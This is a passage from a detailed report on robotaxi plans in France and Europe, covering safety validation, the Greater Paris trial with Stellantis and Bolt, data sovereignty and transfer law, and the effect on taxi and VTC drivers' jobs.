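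The hardest problem is accounting for scenarios that nobody listed. An expert may never imagine a mattress sliding off a roof rack in a tunnel, and recorded traffic may not include one. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, which is a fair legal standard but not a measure of the risk from other situations. Driving on real roads is the only way to measure that risk, and it takes a long time.

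### What a gradual start can show

Deploying in stages lets a company collect those hours without exposing many people to an unproven system. The Lyon vans might begin with safety drivers in a few districts, continue without them in daylight and dry weather, and add night, rain and faster roads later. Each time a safety driver takes over, the van may have made an error. Engineers can replay the moment in simulation to estimate whether the van would have crashed if nobody had stepped in.

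This works well for common faults. If the van mishandles a type of junction once in 500 hours, the fault will show up within a week or so when ten vans drive 12 hours a day. Evidence about rare faults accumulates slowly. After a full year without a dangerous error, the same ten vans would have covered 43,800 hours. That would give 95% confidence only that the rate is below one dangerous error per 14,600 hours, a limit nearly 7,000 times Vincke's target.

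If the true rate were that high, expanding to 100 vans would lead to about 30 dangerous errors the next year. A perfect first year can't rule this out, so an authority would also want results from scenarios before it allowed the larger fleet. It could also look at near misses and sudden braking, which are far more frequent than crashes, and a rise in them would give early warning. They are less useful as proof of safety, because a van can drive smoothly for months and still do something disastrous when it meets the mattress.

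Software updates complicate every stage. Strictly, the 300 million hours would have to come from one version of the software, but collecting them would take 68 years, and Wayve will want to update its model much sooner. The EU regulation requires the van to record which version was running when an incident occurred, so engineers can separate the results by version. Deciding how much of the old evidence still applies is harder. Engineers can usually trace the effects of changing one hand-written rule, but retraining a neural network to handle roadworks better could also change how it treats cyclists. If the CNRV demands all the tests again after every update, Wayve may put off useful safety improvements. If it demands too few, it could miss that a van has lost an ability it had when approved.

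## The Greater Paris project and other European robotaxi trials

The first Stellantis robotaxis in France may not run on Wayve's software. At the conference where it announced the Wayve partnership, Stellantis also presented a trial with the ride-hailing company Bolt and the Métropole du Grand Paris, the public body that groups Paris with 129 surrounding municipalities. The partners call it the Greater Paris Autonomous Driving Living Lab. It would use the same L4-Ready Platforms and Nvidia computer as the Wayve plan but, unlike that plan, it has a location and a starting year.

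### Up to 33 cars in up to five municipalities

The trial would begin in 2028 in up to five municipalities in the north-west of Greater Paris, which the partners have not named. The first phase would test safety, daily operation and links with public transport, according to the joint release from Stellantis and its partners. The partners would then study whether to expand. They hope to reach about 30 municipalities and start commercial operations by 2030, if they get the necessary approvals.

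The Estonian company Bolt would combine the cars, the driving software and its booking app into a service. Stellantis would build the cars, and the Métropole would coordinate the town halls and oversee the evaluation.

The partners want to fill gaps in a transport network that serves 7.2 million people. They mention trips between a station and home, commutes, off-peak travel and major events. Journal Auto adds travel by older people. A hospital worker who finishes at midnight, for example, might still catch a train but miss the last connecting bus. A shared car could cover the last few kilometres when there are too few passengers to fill a bus.

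Robotaxi trips in places with poor public transport are useful but hard to make money from. A June report by the news agency AFP, carried by Boursorama, described a standoff between companies, which want to work in dense urban areas, the only profitable ones, and politicians, who want shared vehicles where public transport is poor. The Greater Paris project is a compromise, since it covers a dense region but concentrates on journeys that existing transport there serves badly.

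Charlotte Eisner, who handles commercialisation at Bolt, told the conference that the company was ready to invest and launch up to 33 vehicles at first. At 20 trips each, they would make 660 trips a day, enough for a test but tiny for a region of this size. Five municipalities would get six or seven cars each, so having two in the workshop would noticeably lengthen the wait. To expand, Bolt wants lighter regulation and a clear path to large-scale commercial service, but the authorities want to see the trial's results before they allow expansion.

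The partners promise an independent evaluation of safety, passenger acceptance, social and environmental effects, and costs before any expansion. They plan to support it with aggregated operational data. This data can show how long people waited or how far the cars drove empty, but an evaluator would need records of individual incidents to judge the driving. The trial would use Level 4 vehicles, but under a French trial permit they could still have a safety driver on board in 2028.

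### Whether Pony.ai will supply the software

Journal Auto presents the Chinese company Pony.ai as an alliance member that will supply the driving software. The joint release lists only three partners and calls Pony.ai a "potential provider", as does CNA's *Bolt, Stellantis plan autonomous driving experiment in Greater Paris from 2028*. The release is more reliable on what the partners agreed, so the choice of software is still open, at least formally.

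Pony.ai is still the clear favourite because Stellantis has worked with it for a year. *Stellantis and Pony.ai Partner to Advance Robotaxi Development in Europe* (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum to put Pony.ai's software in the electric version of the K0 van, starting with Peugeot e-Traveller test vehicles in Luxembourg. In June 2026, Stellantis, Bolt and Pony.ai launched a joint test programme there, to which Stellantis contributed a midsize van.

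The 2025 memorandum also included plans for a gradual rollout across European cities from 2026. The Greater Paris trial would start two years later, which is a reason to treat its start date with some caution.

According to Stellantis, its partnership with Bolt also rests on a non-binding memorandum, which leaves the commercial terms and each company's responsibilities to later contracts. Bolt calls the partnership a step towards having 100,000 autonomous vehicles on its platform by 2035. The consultancy BCG, in a forecast that AFP cited, expects only 120,000 robotaxis in all of Europe.

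Unlike Wayve, Pony.ai runs a regular service with nobody at the wheel. *Uber-Aktie höher* (2026), a dpa-AFX report published by finanzen.at, lists it among the companies that have long offered such rides in large Chinese cities. AFP put Pony.ai's fleet at 1,700 cars in June, with a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. This is strong evidence that the software can manage without a driver on streets it knows, but weaker evidence that it can do so in a Peugeot van in the Paris suburbs, where drivers often have to give way to traffic from a side street on their right.

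Clubic's *Bolt et Stellantis préparent des véhicules autonomes dans le Grand Paris* reports that Bolt had just chosen Nvidia's Alpamayo software for its planned Lucid robotaxis. Alpamayo could probably also run on the Nvidia computer in the Greater Paris cars, so it is a possible replacement for Pony.ai.

### No decision yet from the European Commission

The partners have submitted their project to Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities), an initiative to move European cities from isolated trials to larger Level 4 fleets. The European Commission's *Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities) Initiative to bring autonomous driving technology* (2026) sets a target of at least 100 vehicles by 2030 for participating cities, about three times the size of Bolt's first fleet. It also requires partnerships to be "EU-centric", built around European carmakers and technology companies, though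 foreign partners may take part.

Clubic points out that Chinese driving software is hard to reconcile with this condition. Bolt and Stellantis give the project a good claim to be European, but the software controls how the car drives. The condition may explain why the release calls Pony.ai only a potential provider, although none of the partners has said so.

OKDiario reported in October that the project depended on selection by the European Commission. By 4 December the Commission had not announced a selection. It had received 39 expressions of interest and will use them to shape the next phase, according to its *European cities set out ambitions for autonomous mobility under ADACities*. Connected Automated Driving's *ADACities Call for Expression of Interest Published* (2026) gives the deadline for these as 20 October. The partners announced their project in Paris three days later.

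The next step is a separate call for proposals under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, open until 16 February 2027. Cities can apply whether or not they sent an expression of interest, so Greater Paris has no reserved place. Ufuk Avrupa, a Turkish information site on EU research funding, puts the call's budget at €15 million, based on a draft. If one project won all of it, it would have €150,000 for each of 100 vehicles to cover several years of work.

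The partners could probably go ahead without being selected, since the French transport minister grants trial permits and Bolt says it is prepared to invest. But they would lose a possible subsidy, and the applicants told the Commission that it was hard to sustain services financially after the testing phase.

Commercial service in 2030 would need more than a trial permit. Clubic correctly reports that France has never authorised a commercial robotaxi. Its claim that no French text yet covers commercial on-demand robotaxis is slightly overstated, given the 2021 decree on automated passenger services.

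### How it compares with the Wayve partnership

| | Greater Paris project | Wayve partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stellantis L4-Ready Platform, model not named | Stellantis L4-Ready Platform, model not named |
| Computer | Nvidia Hyperion with Halos | Nvidia Hyperion with Halos OS |
| Driving software | Pony.ai, as a potential supplier | Wayve AI Driver |
| Operator | Bolt | Not named; Uber appears only in press reports |
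| Place | Up to five municipalities in north-west Greater Paris | France, then the EU; no city named |
| Date | Trial from 2028, commercial service by 2030 | None |
| First fleet | Up to 33 vehicles | Not disclosed |
| Conditions | Regulatory approvals, an independent evaluation and, by press accounts, selection under ADACities | Regulatory approvals; local operators are to lead talks with unions and cities |

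Wayve and its partners have settled whose software will drive their cars but not where or when the cars will run, while the Greater Paris partners have a rough place and date but have not confirmed the software. The Greater Paris plan is more useful to a mayor or a bus company, who can prepare for a trial in 2028 and ask for an explanation if it doesn't happen. Journal Auto called it the more concrete of the two projects, which is a fair description of the plans, but the Greater Paris cars are not necessarily any closer to driving themselves, since both projects are waiting for the same vehicle base.

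### What Stellantis gains by backing both

Stellantis supplies the vehicles regardless of whose software succeeds. In their June release, Stellantis, Wayve and Uber cited a growing industry consensus that an "ecosystem" of companies is the most efficient way to expand.

The main benefit is that Stellantis can spread the cost of the backup brakes, steering and power supplies over more customers. Bolt and Uber compete for the same passengers, and Stellantis could end up selling cars to both. Stellantis could also apply lessons from one project to another. If engineers in Luxembourg found that a backup brake wore out too quickly with Pony.ai's software in control, Stellantis could fix the brake before Wayve's version of the van drove on French streets.

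Having two projects also protects Stellantis from problems that affect only one of them. If European rules shut out Chinese driving software, it would still have Wayve. It would also still have Pony.ai, which has already removed safety drivers in China, if Wayve took years to do the same.

The protection is only partial, because both projects need the same van, the same Nvidia computer and approval from the same authorities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these shared parts have a 70% chance of being ready by 2030, and that each project's software and operator have an independent 50% chance. One project alone would then succeed with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. With two, the chance that at least one succeeds is

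0.7 × (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 53%

This is a real improvement, but a third or fourth software partner could never raise the figure above 70%. Beyond a certain point, Stellantis would do better to spend its money on the van.

The arrangement is also somewhat odd because Stellantis owns shares in Wayve, which would face a stronger competitor if Pony.ai succeeded in Paris.

### Clichy and the shuttles south-west of Paris

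Two other French projects aim for 2028. In Clichy, on the north-western edge of Paris, the town hall is working with G7, the largest taxi company in France, and the French firm Milla. Kapela reports that G7 and Milla plan to put ten vehicles into service in 2028 and hope to have a hundred in 2030. The electric cars would take residents to train and metro stations and help older people get around, according to OKDiario.

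Olivier (2026) reports in *Clichy veut des robotaxis* that the cars will have someone at the wheel at first, and that the partners are still preparing a European application to test them. He wrote after the ADACities deadline of 20 October, so the application may be for the Horizon Europe call. Bolt also wants to begin in the part of Greater Paris that includes Clichy, so the two services could compete for passengers outside the same stations.

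Île-de-France Mobilités, the regional transport authority, has chosen shuttles instead of robotaxis. *Île-de-France Mobilités lance le premier projet régional concret de navette autonome* (Kapela, 2026) describes an on-demand service that will begin at Paris-Saclay, a research and university area south-west of the capital. The pilot, due in early 2028, also covers Versailles Grand Parc and Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines. The region wants more than 100 shuttles by 2030 on an annual budget of €20 million, or at most €200,000 per shuttle per year. This annual budget is larger than the draft budget for the whole ADACities call.

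This steady public budget could matter more than the technology. Hervé de Tréglodé, a transport expert who has advised the French government's strategy body, told AFP that American and Chinese companies start in one district, remove the safety driver and then launch a commercial service with heavy investment, rather than stopping after a six-month test. AFP counted more than 300 French experiments in ten years, almost all using shuttles on modest budgets, and none led to a commercial service.

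The public may also be more ready for shuttles than for robotaxis. In an October Harris Interactive poll cited by the transport ministry, nearly two in three French people said they would use fully automated public transport. The question did not cover robotaxis.

### Zagreb, Munich and Madrid

Zagreb has the most advanced robotaxi service in the EU. The Croatian start-up Verne opened it in April with about ten cars. Passengers pay for their rides and can book them through Uber. In June, AFP reported that safety operators sat in the cars with their hands on their laps. By mid-November, Verne was also testing cars with no safety driver on a route to the airport. dpa-AFX describes these runs as tests, separate from the paid rides, so they are not yet a driverless taxi service.

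Verne's robotaxis in Zagreb are also the closest preview of the Greater Paris trial, because they use Pony.ai's software. The vehicles are quite different, though. Verne had planned to use its own car, but switched to converted Chinese electric cars after delays. Its experience can help show how Pony.ai's software performs in European traffic, but not whether a Stellantis van would stop safely after a brake failure.

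In Munich, Uber and the Chinese company Momenta began carrying customers on 18 November. The rides are free for now, and every trip has a safety driver. Uber offers them only to selected users in the north of the city, who get in and out at fixed stops. The cars run under Level 4 test permits from the German vehicle authority.

Uber is testing a second system in Munich, from Autobrains and Nvidia. It uses six cameras and no lidar, whereas Momenta's cars have lidar, cameras and radar. The city will be able to compare the two approaches on similar streets, which could interest French officials considering Wayve's software.

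Madrid has more robotaxi announcements than results so far. Earlier in the year, the Chinese company WeRide announced a trial there with Uber. Bolt plans to test its Lucid cars with Nvidia's software in the city in 2027, and Waymo expects to carry its first Madrid passengers that year. None of these plans should count as a paid or driverless service until it opens as one.

Waymo has also been mapping Munich since the autumn and wants to start a regular driverless service there at the end of 2027. If it keeps to that date, the service will start before Bolt's trial in Greater Paris.

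## European control of the technology and the data

Customers in Zagreb and Munich can already book robotaxis with Chinese driving software through the American company Uber. Thomas Matagne had warned in May 2026 that Europe was heading for this kind of arrangement. The Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, the French government's planning office, published Matagne's *Reprendre la main sur le véhicule autonome* in a series of ideas from outside authors, so it is advice, not government policy.

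Matagne's evidence that Europe is behind is mostly about rides and money. Waymo announced more than 250,000 paid rides a week in May 2025, and a leaked figure for December was above 450,000. The company had reportedly spent a billion dollars a year on research and development for over a decade. In Europe, officials and investors lost interest after the slow shuttle trials of 2015 to 2022, and two promising French shuttle makers, Navya and EasyMile, ended up in receivership or a piecemeal sale. Navya is still operating, and its chief executive spoke at the October conference. Matagne also cites a Goldman Sachs model in which China's robotaxi fleet grows from 4,100 in 2025 to 500,000 in 2030, but a forecast is weaker evidence than paid rides.

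Matagne writes that Europe has not mastered self-driving technology, but he lists Wayve's London project among the deployments that France should catch up with. The size of Europe's lag therefore depends partly on whether Britain is counted as European, as does much of the argument about the Paris partnership.

### Leading the system instead of the vehicle

Matagne wants Europe to catch up on driving software, but he thinks it could lead in organising the whole transport system rather than the vehicle alone, as the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan (2026) described it in its invitation to the report's launch.

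French cars carry 1.6 people on average, and only 1.07 on the way to work. By Matagne's figures, Waymo's cars average 0.73 because about 44% of their travel is empty. If robotaxis replaced private cars trip for trip, they could add to traffic. Buses avoid this because the operator plans the route first and passengers join it for part of the way. Matagne would run four-seat driverless vehicles the same way.

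He tested the idea by simulating commutes on a 30-kilometre corridor into Nantes, at a fixed cost of €0.30 per vehicle-kilometre. Robotaxis raised the yearly cost by almost €5 million, or 31%, which implies a current cost of about €16 million. Shared vehicles raised occupancy from 1 to 1.4 people and cut the yearly cost by €3.8 million. Both systems needed 50% to 75% fewer vehicles than today.

The example favours Matagne's conclusion. Commuters travel in the same direction at about the same time, so shared vehicles fill easily and robotaxis drive back empty for the next passenger. Both effects would be smaller in central Lyon on a Saturday evening. The costs also leave out the value of working or resting in the car, as he acknowledges, and the extra time that shared trips may take.

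Matagne also has a commercial interest, because he founded Ecov, which runs carpool lines where drivers pick up passengers at fixed stops. An annex to his report, the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan's *Services express routiers* (2026), presents Ecov's model as an early version of the system he recommends. He may well be right about empty robotaxis, but Ecov would gain if the government agreed with him.

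His proposals fall into four groups:

- Governments, companies and researchers would agree on a European plan for road transport that includes driverless vehicles.
- Local authorities would start now with express coaches, carpool lines, interchange stops and reserved lanes.
- Europe would finance two or three developers of driving software, each with several hundred million to a few billion euros over five years, partly through public orders.
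- It would spend similar sums on two or three companies whose software supervises fleets and matches vehicles to passengers. France would also open five to ten pilot areas to large fleets in 2026.

Matagne would accept American or Chinese driving software in early European fleets as a temporary measure. He also says it is unimaginable to leave control of road transport to foreign and possibly hostile powers. The two positions are consistent only if Europe could later replace the foreign supplier.

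### Three meanings of sovereignty

French officials and companies use "sovereignty" to mean at least three things. The first is ownership, meaning which company holds the rights to a technology and which government that company answers to. The second is replaceability, the practical ability to change supplier without stopping the service for years. The third is legal control of data, which depends on whose laws decide who may read and use it.

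A country can have domestic ownership, a choice of suppliers or control over access to data without having the other two. A French company might own a product that nobody else can supply, leaving its customers as dependent as they would be on a foreign monopoly. A foreign part is less of a problem if it has several good substitutes. A French firm can own a server in Lyon while engineers in California read everything on it.

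The table applies these meanings to each layer of the Wayve partnership.

| Layer | Company and jurisdiction | How replaceable | Control of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stellantis, a Dutch-registered group with major engineering centres in France | Difficult after approval | Stellantis's rights to the recordings not disclosed |
| Driving software | Wayve, United Kingdom | Possible, with new tests and approval | Wayve's right to train on French data not disclosed |
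| Chips and operating system | Nvidia, United States | Very difficult once the car is designed around them | Nvidia's access to recordings and fault logs not disclosed |
| Booking service | Not disclosed; only press reports name Uber, United States | Fairly easy technically, harder if customers are loyal to one app | Would normally hold names, trips and payments |
| Remote supervision | Not disclosed | Unknown | Would probably need live video and location |
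| Recorded data | No host named | Depends on contracts and file formats | Storage, access and training terms not disclosed |

The difference between ownership and replaceability is clearest in the driving software. Wayve's software has already replaced Nvidia's in the plans once, so a change of supplier is possible in principle. But the known alternatives for Stellantis's robotaxis are Nvidia's software and Pony.ai's, so France could fairly easily replace a British supplier and end up with an American or Chinese one.

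Changing the carmaker would not remove the dependence on Nvidia either. Rochard reports in *Nvidia équipe les futurs robotaxis de Volvo, Mercedes et Volkswagen en Europe* that Volvo, Mercedes, Volkswagen and the Swedish truck company Einride have also chosen Nvidia's Hyperion. So has Bolt, for at least 25,000 planned Lucid robotaxis. A city that replaced the Stellantis van with a driverless Volkswagen would probably still be using Nvidia's computer. Chips already installed would keep working if Nvidia stopped selling them, so a break with the company would first affect spare parts, security updates and new vehicles.

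The remote supervisor matters more from day to day because it can stop the fleet. Matagne names two French companies already working in this area, the shuttle operator Beti and the on-demand transport company Padam. The unnamed local partners in charge of transport operations could also take on supervision.

### The case for the partnership

Without a project like this, a French city that wants driverless taxis in the next few years may have to buy a complete service from a foreign company such as Waymo, which both develops the driving software and runs the service. The city would get rides and some local jobs in cleaning and maintenance, but few French engineers would learn how the system works.

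Under the Wayve plan, Stellantis would at least learn how to build and certify a driverless car, with some of the work presumably in France. The software would come from Wayve, which is based in a neighbouring country and sells to many carmakers. A French authority could also negotiate separately over the vehicles, the supervision and the booking app, which is hard to do with a single supplier.

Wayve has already raised $2.8 billion, about as much as Matagne would give one of his European champions over five years. A new EU company would start with less experience and spend those years trying to catch up. British software is the nearest thing to a European option at this scale for a government that wants cars on the road by about 2028.

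The weak point is that Wayve could become American-owned. American companies already own part of it, and one of them could try to buy the rest. Google bought another London AI company, DeepMind, in 2014. The British government might block such a sale, but France would have little say because Wayve is a British company. A contract that let Stellantis keep using the last approved version of the software would protect France better than relying on Wayve being based in Britain.

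### What French companies fear

Some French companies at the October conference warned of technological dependence, lost industrial expertise and weaker control over mobility data. According to Kapela, the warning concerned the American and Chinese groups now interested in Europe, including their projects with European partners. It therefore applies directly to Nvidia, and to Uber if it takes part, but only by extension to Wayve.

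France could lose expertise even if the partnership succeeds. Stellantis's engineers would learn to connect Wayve's software to brakes and sensors, while Wayve's researchers decided how to train the model. A young French engineer who wanted to work on driving models might have to join Wayve. Small French developers such as Milla could also lose the public orders they need to grow. Luc Chatel, president of the French automotive industry body PFA, said the industry must not fall behind international operators.

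In a written parliamentary question to the industry minister, *Souveraineté industrielle européenne et avenir du véhicule autonome*, Juvin called it worrying how far France and the EU had fallen behind.

The fear of losing expertise seems better founded than the fear of dependence, because Milla's plans are so small that France would depend on someone in any case. French engineers could still learn something valuable if the partners agree to do some of the model development in France.

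### "Made with Europe" and "sovereign AI"

Anne-Marie Idrac, the former transport minister, does not think Europe can make every part itself. At the round table in May, she called for "Made with Europe" instead of "Made in Europe", according to Kapela. She sees supervision, maintenance and the relationship with passengers as the layers that matter, and thinks Europeans should specialise in combining technologies from different suppliers.

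Idrac's approach is close to Matagne's position but more realistic about the next few years. A French operator that supervised the cars and dealt with the passengers could put pressure on Wayve if it had another supplier available. If every car depended on one company's software, that company would set the price, and the operator would still have to maintain the cars and handle complaints. Idrac's approach therefore requires that the operator be able to switch suppliers, and somebody has to pay to keep a second option ready.

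Tabarot sounded stricter in October, when he called for full control of France's digital and industrial sovereignty. If full control meant owning every layer of the technology, no car with an Nvidia computer could meet that standard. His support for the partnership suggests that he means something narrower.

Wayve uses the word "sovereign" more freely. Nourie Boraie, its head of European policy, told the conference that the company wanted to develop a "sovereign AI solution" in France, as Journal Auto reports, but she did not define the term. The software is British, so if sovereignty means ownership, it is sovereign for Britain more than for France. It could still be sovereign for France in a useful sense if, for example, the French service ran on computers under French control and could continue without Wayve's permission. Wayve has announced no such terms, so for now the phrase is mainly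 marketing.

### What the cars would record

The partners have not published what the French cars will record, but the equipment gives a fair idea. If the cars carry all of Hyperion's sensors, the outside cameras will film faces, number plates and shop windows, the cabin cameras will film passengers, and the microphones may pick up voices. The computer can also log the car's position, planned path, brake and steering commands, and any faults. The booking service would add the customer's name, payment details, pick-up point and destination.

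Under EU law, data is personal if it relates to an identifiable person. That certainly includes a record of one customer's weekly trips to a clinic, and it includes most video of a street with people in it, but rarely a brake-pressure reading alone.

Storing everything would take a lot of space. Assume that each of the 14 outside cameras produces compressed video at 5 megabits per second. One car then generates

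14 × 5 = 70 megabits per second ≈ 31.5 gigabytes per hour

or 315 gigabytes in a ten-hour day. A hundred cars would produce about 11.5 petabytes a year, a sizeable addition even to Wayve's existing collection. Operators would probably keep only the clips most useful for training, such as near misses.

Blurring faces before storage would protect the privacy of passers-by, but a crude blur could make the clips less useful by hiding details such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. Developers can use more careful methods, such as replacing the face with an artificial one looking in the same direction. The partners have not said whether they will use any of these methods.

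The ministry wants projects with European industrial partners and data stored in Europe, according to OKDiario. It is not clear whether "Europe" means the EU. A data centre in London would be in Europe but outside the EU's jurisdiction. The ministry has not published a rule making European storage a condition of approval.

### Sending data to Britain and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not generally require companies to keep personal data in Europe, but it limits how they may send it abroad. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* describes the two main ways to do so. The European Commission can issue an adequacy decision, which recognises that a country protects personal data well enough, or the company can provide its own safeguards, usually contract clauses that the Commission has written.

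The European Commission has recognised Britain's data protection as adequate since 2021, and in December 2025 it renewed that decision until December 2031. Stellantis or a French operator could therefore send video to Wayve in London without extra transfer safeguards, though it would still need a lawful reason to collect and use the video. The Commission can withdraw the decision early if British data protection weakens.

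The American route is less secure. A 2023 decision covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a set of privacy commitments. The EU's highest court had struck down two earlier arrangements, but Wery (2025) reported in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* that the EU's General Court upheld the new one in September 2025. French lawmaker Philippe Latombe has appealed to the highest court, and Grande (2026) reports in *Microsoft Joins Fight To Preserve EU-US Data Transfer Pact* that Microsoft has permission to support the Commission in the case.

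On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. This created a new problem for the 2023 decision, which relied partly on the FTC's independence because the agency enforces the framework against American companies. Mondaq's *Adekvansbeslutet för dataöverföringar mellan EU och USA utmanas* reports that noyb, the Austrian privacy group that published *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, asked the Commission to withdraw the decision and plans to challenge it in court. The General Court assessed American protection as it stood in 2023, so its judgment does not settle whether that protection is still adequate.

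The framework applies for now. In November, Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* quoted officials from both sides who were confident that it remained valid. They run the framework and would be expected to defend it, but only the Commission or the EU's courts can end it. Nvidia or Uber would be wise to have contract clauses ready before relying on it for a service that may not start until 2028.

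### Who can read the data, and who can learn from it

Keeping the recordings on a server in France would not stop people elsewhere from reading them. TikTok stored European users' data in the United States, Malaysia and Singapore, but let staff in China open it remotely. Mondaq's *June Data Wrap* reports that the Irish data protection authority treated this access as an unlawful transfer to China and fined the company €530 million in 2025. The Irish High Court upheld the fine in June 2026. TikTok had used the standard contract clauses, so the clauses alone are not always enough to make such access lawful.

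Suppose a Lyon van brakes late for a cyclist and the operator saves the video in Paris. If a Wayve engineer in London opens the file, the operator has in effect transferred it to Britain. If an Nvidia engineer in California opens it to look for a camera fault, the American rules apply. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can also demand data that American companies control, wherever it is stored. If an American company hosted the video, they could therefore demand it even if nobody outside France had opened it.

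Training raises a different problem, because Wayve could train its model in a French data centre and send only the updated parameters to London. The video would stay in France, so the transfer rules would probably not apply unless someone could recover personal details from the model. What the model had learned from Lyon's cyclists would then be available in every car that Wayve's customers sell, including those of Stellantis's competitors. This is normal for the industry, and French passengers would benefit in the same way from lessons learned in London. Stellantis lists continuous improvement from real-world data among the advantages of Wayve's software in private cars.

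The June memorandum with Uber left licensing to later agreements, according to Stellantis, and the French project will need similar contracts. Stellantis and the French operator could still use these to ask, in return, that the operator get its own copy of the recordings in a format that another developer could use for training. If Wayve later raised its price or changed owner, a new supplier could then start with several years of French driving data.

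## Drivers' jobs and the cost of supervision

A driverless taxi service in France would compete with more than 100,000 people who drive passengers for a living. It would still need staff, and whether it could charge less than those drivers would depend largely on how many staff it needed per car.

### Taxis and VTCs

France had 62,800 taxi permits and about 71,000 active private-hire (VTC) drivers in 2024, according to Simon (2026) in *Les taxis et VTC*, the official annual report on the trade. More than one driver can share a taxi, so the permit figure is not a count of drivers. The VTC figure covers people who made at least 100 trips through apps and worked at least 20 days in the year. There were 26,000 active VTC drivers in 2017, according to Institut Sapiens' *Transport public particulier de personnes à l'ère des plateformes et du VTC* (2026).

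Taxi and VTC drivers both need a professional card, usually after an exam. A taxi driver also needs a permit from the local authority, which limits how many it issues. In return, only taxis may wait or cruise for passengers on the street. VTC drivers can work anywhere in France, with no limit on their number, but may only carry passengers who have booked. Taxi permits issued since October 2014 cannot be sold, but older ones can, sometimes for large sums, so a driver who bought one has in effect paid for protection from competition.

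Self-employed taxi and VTC drivers made an average of €1,540 a month in 2024, the lowest of any sector in Insee's *Le pouvoir d'achat des revenus d'activité rebondit pour les non-salariés classiques*. That average excludes drivers registered under micro-entrepreneur status, a simplified regime for small businesses. Those drivers made €730 a month in 2022, according to Insee's *Transports et entreposage* (2025), and their income fell by 14.5% in real terms in 2024.

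These averages combine taxi and VTC drivers. Brasseur and Lambrey separated the two and found that in 2016 taxi drivers made €1,230 a month and VTC drivers €570. Actual incomes are probably higher than the official figures, because Insee relies on social security records. Caradisiac's *Chauffeurs VTC* cites a 2022 finding that about 90% of VTC drivers under-declared their income.

Simon's data on individual trips come from the platforms, so under-declaration doesn't affect them. In autumn 2024, VTC drivers received an average of €17.20 per trip, down from €18.40 a year earlier, and they made about 7.5 trips per working day over the year. Drivers have to pay for the car, fuel and insurance out of this. According to figures an MP gave to the Assemblée nationale, car rental alone costs €600 to €1,200 a month, and the platforms take 20% to 25% of the fare in commission.

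### An old dispute and a new kind of car

In May 2025, hundreds of taxis occupied a boulevard near the transport ministry in Paris. The protest began over new health insurance rates for transporting patients, but drivers were also angry about VTCs illegally looking for passengers around stations and airports. TV5Monde's *Taxis en grève* (2025) reports that Tabarot promised to "hit hard" with inspections and that the government was considering a minimum booking period for VTCs. Uber accused the government of giving in to the taxi lobby.

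Rachid Boudjema, president of the taxi federation UNT, told Europe 1's *Contrôle des VTC* that the minister was the first willing to really separate the taxi and VTC trades. Fabian Tosolini of the VTC union Union-Indépendants agreed that there were far too many VTCs, but blamed the platforms. He said the surplus had made waits between trips so long that some drivers parked illegally near airports to survive.

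VTC drivers held their own protest on 27 January 2026. *Mobilisation des chauffeurs de VTC* (Lottiaux, 2026) reports that they complained about the platforms' expansion and the number of drivers, which they said was lowering incomes. That month, ministry inspectors were studying a freeze on the number of VTC vehicles. So taxi and VTC drivers both think the market has too many cars, and robotaxis would add more.

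A robotaxi fits neither licence because it has no driver to take the exam. If the law treated VTAs as VTCs, they would need a booking for every trip, but there would be no cap on their number. Local authorities could cap them if they counted as taxis, but the cars could then pick people up on the street. A third category would need its own rules on matters such as where an empty car may wait. To taxi drivers, a VTA parked outside the Gare de Lyon until its next booking would look much like the VTCs they protested against. And if the government froze the number of VTCs but not VTAs, the platforms could add cars only by adding driverless ones.

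French taxi and VTC organisations and unions do not appear to have responded publicly to the Paris partnership by early December, or to have taken a prominent position on driverless cars in 2025 or 2026, though they may have made comments that received little coverage. Boudjema and Tosolini were talking about cars with drivers, so their statements should not be read as views on Wayve. The taxi company G7 has its own driverless project in Clichy, but a dispatch company can gain from automation even if its drivers lose work.

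### The minister's case for the VTA

Tabarot told the October conference that taxi drivers do more than drive people from A to B. According to Kapela's report of the speech, he said the job involves human contact and assistance, and that drivers are present throughout the country. He therefore avoids the word "robotaxi", which suggests that a machine does the whole job. The ministry thinks VTAs could fill gaps that taxis and VTCs leave today.

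His argument is strong for a large part of taxi work. Europe 1 reports that French health insurance spent €3.07 billion on taxi transport for patients in 2024. That averages about €49,000 for each of the 62,800 taxi permits, though not every taxi carries patients. A person coming home from dialysis may need help walking as much as a ride. About 4% of Paris taxis can carry a passenger in a wheelchair, compared with 0.4% of VTCs. But the same argument casts some doubt on the French driverless projects meant to help older people get around.

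For VTC drivers it is much weaker, because many of their passengers want little more than the ride. Nearly three-quarters of app trips start in the Paris region, and the busiest hour is from 11 p.m. to midnight. By Simon's figures, only about 13% of trips start or end within 500 metres of a railway station. A VTA that only linked homes to stations would therefore overlap with a small part of VTC work and could reasonably be said to complement it.

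The Paris announcement does not limit Wayve's cars to such trips, however. Shared driverless services in rural and suburban areas have no business model yet, according to Médias24's *Robotaxis*, so the companies have little reason to operate outside dense cities. If the government wants VTAs to fill gaps, it will probably have to go beyond changing the name and either restrict where they run or pay for the unprofitable trips.

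### What happened to drivers elsewhere

The best evidence on earnings comes from Wuhan in China, where the technology company Baidu launched a driverless taxi service in 2022. The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) describes a study by Chinese and American researchers who collected more than 200,000 daily observations of conventional taxi drivers. After robotaxis arrived, the drivers' average daily income fell by 11%, and they worked longer, became more stressed and started looking for other jobs.

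The Irish Times also cites a report which found that taxi drivers' pay per trip fell in San Francisco and several other American cities after robotaxis appeared. This is weaker evidence, because pay can fall for other reasons. For example, French VTC drivers' pay per trip fell by about 7% in a year when the apps had no robotaxis.

If a VTC driver's takings fell by 11% and costs stayed the same, the driver's income would fall by a larger percentage. For example, a driver who receives €3,000 a month from the platforms and spends €1,500 on the car, fuel and insurance has an income of €1,500. Losing 11% of takings, or €330, would reduce that income to €1,170, a fall of 22%.

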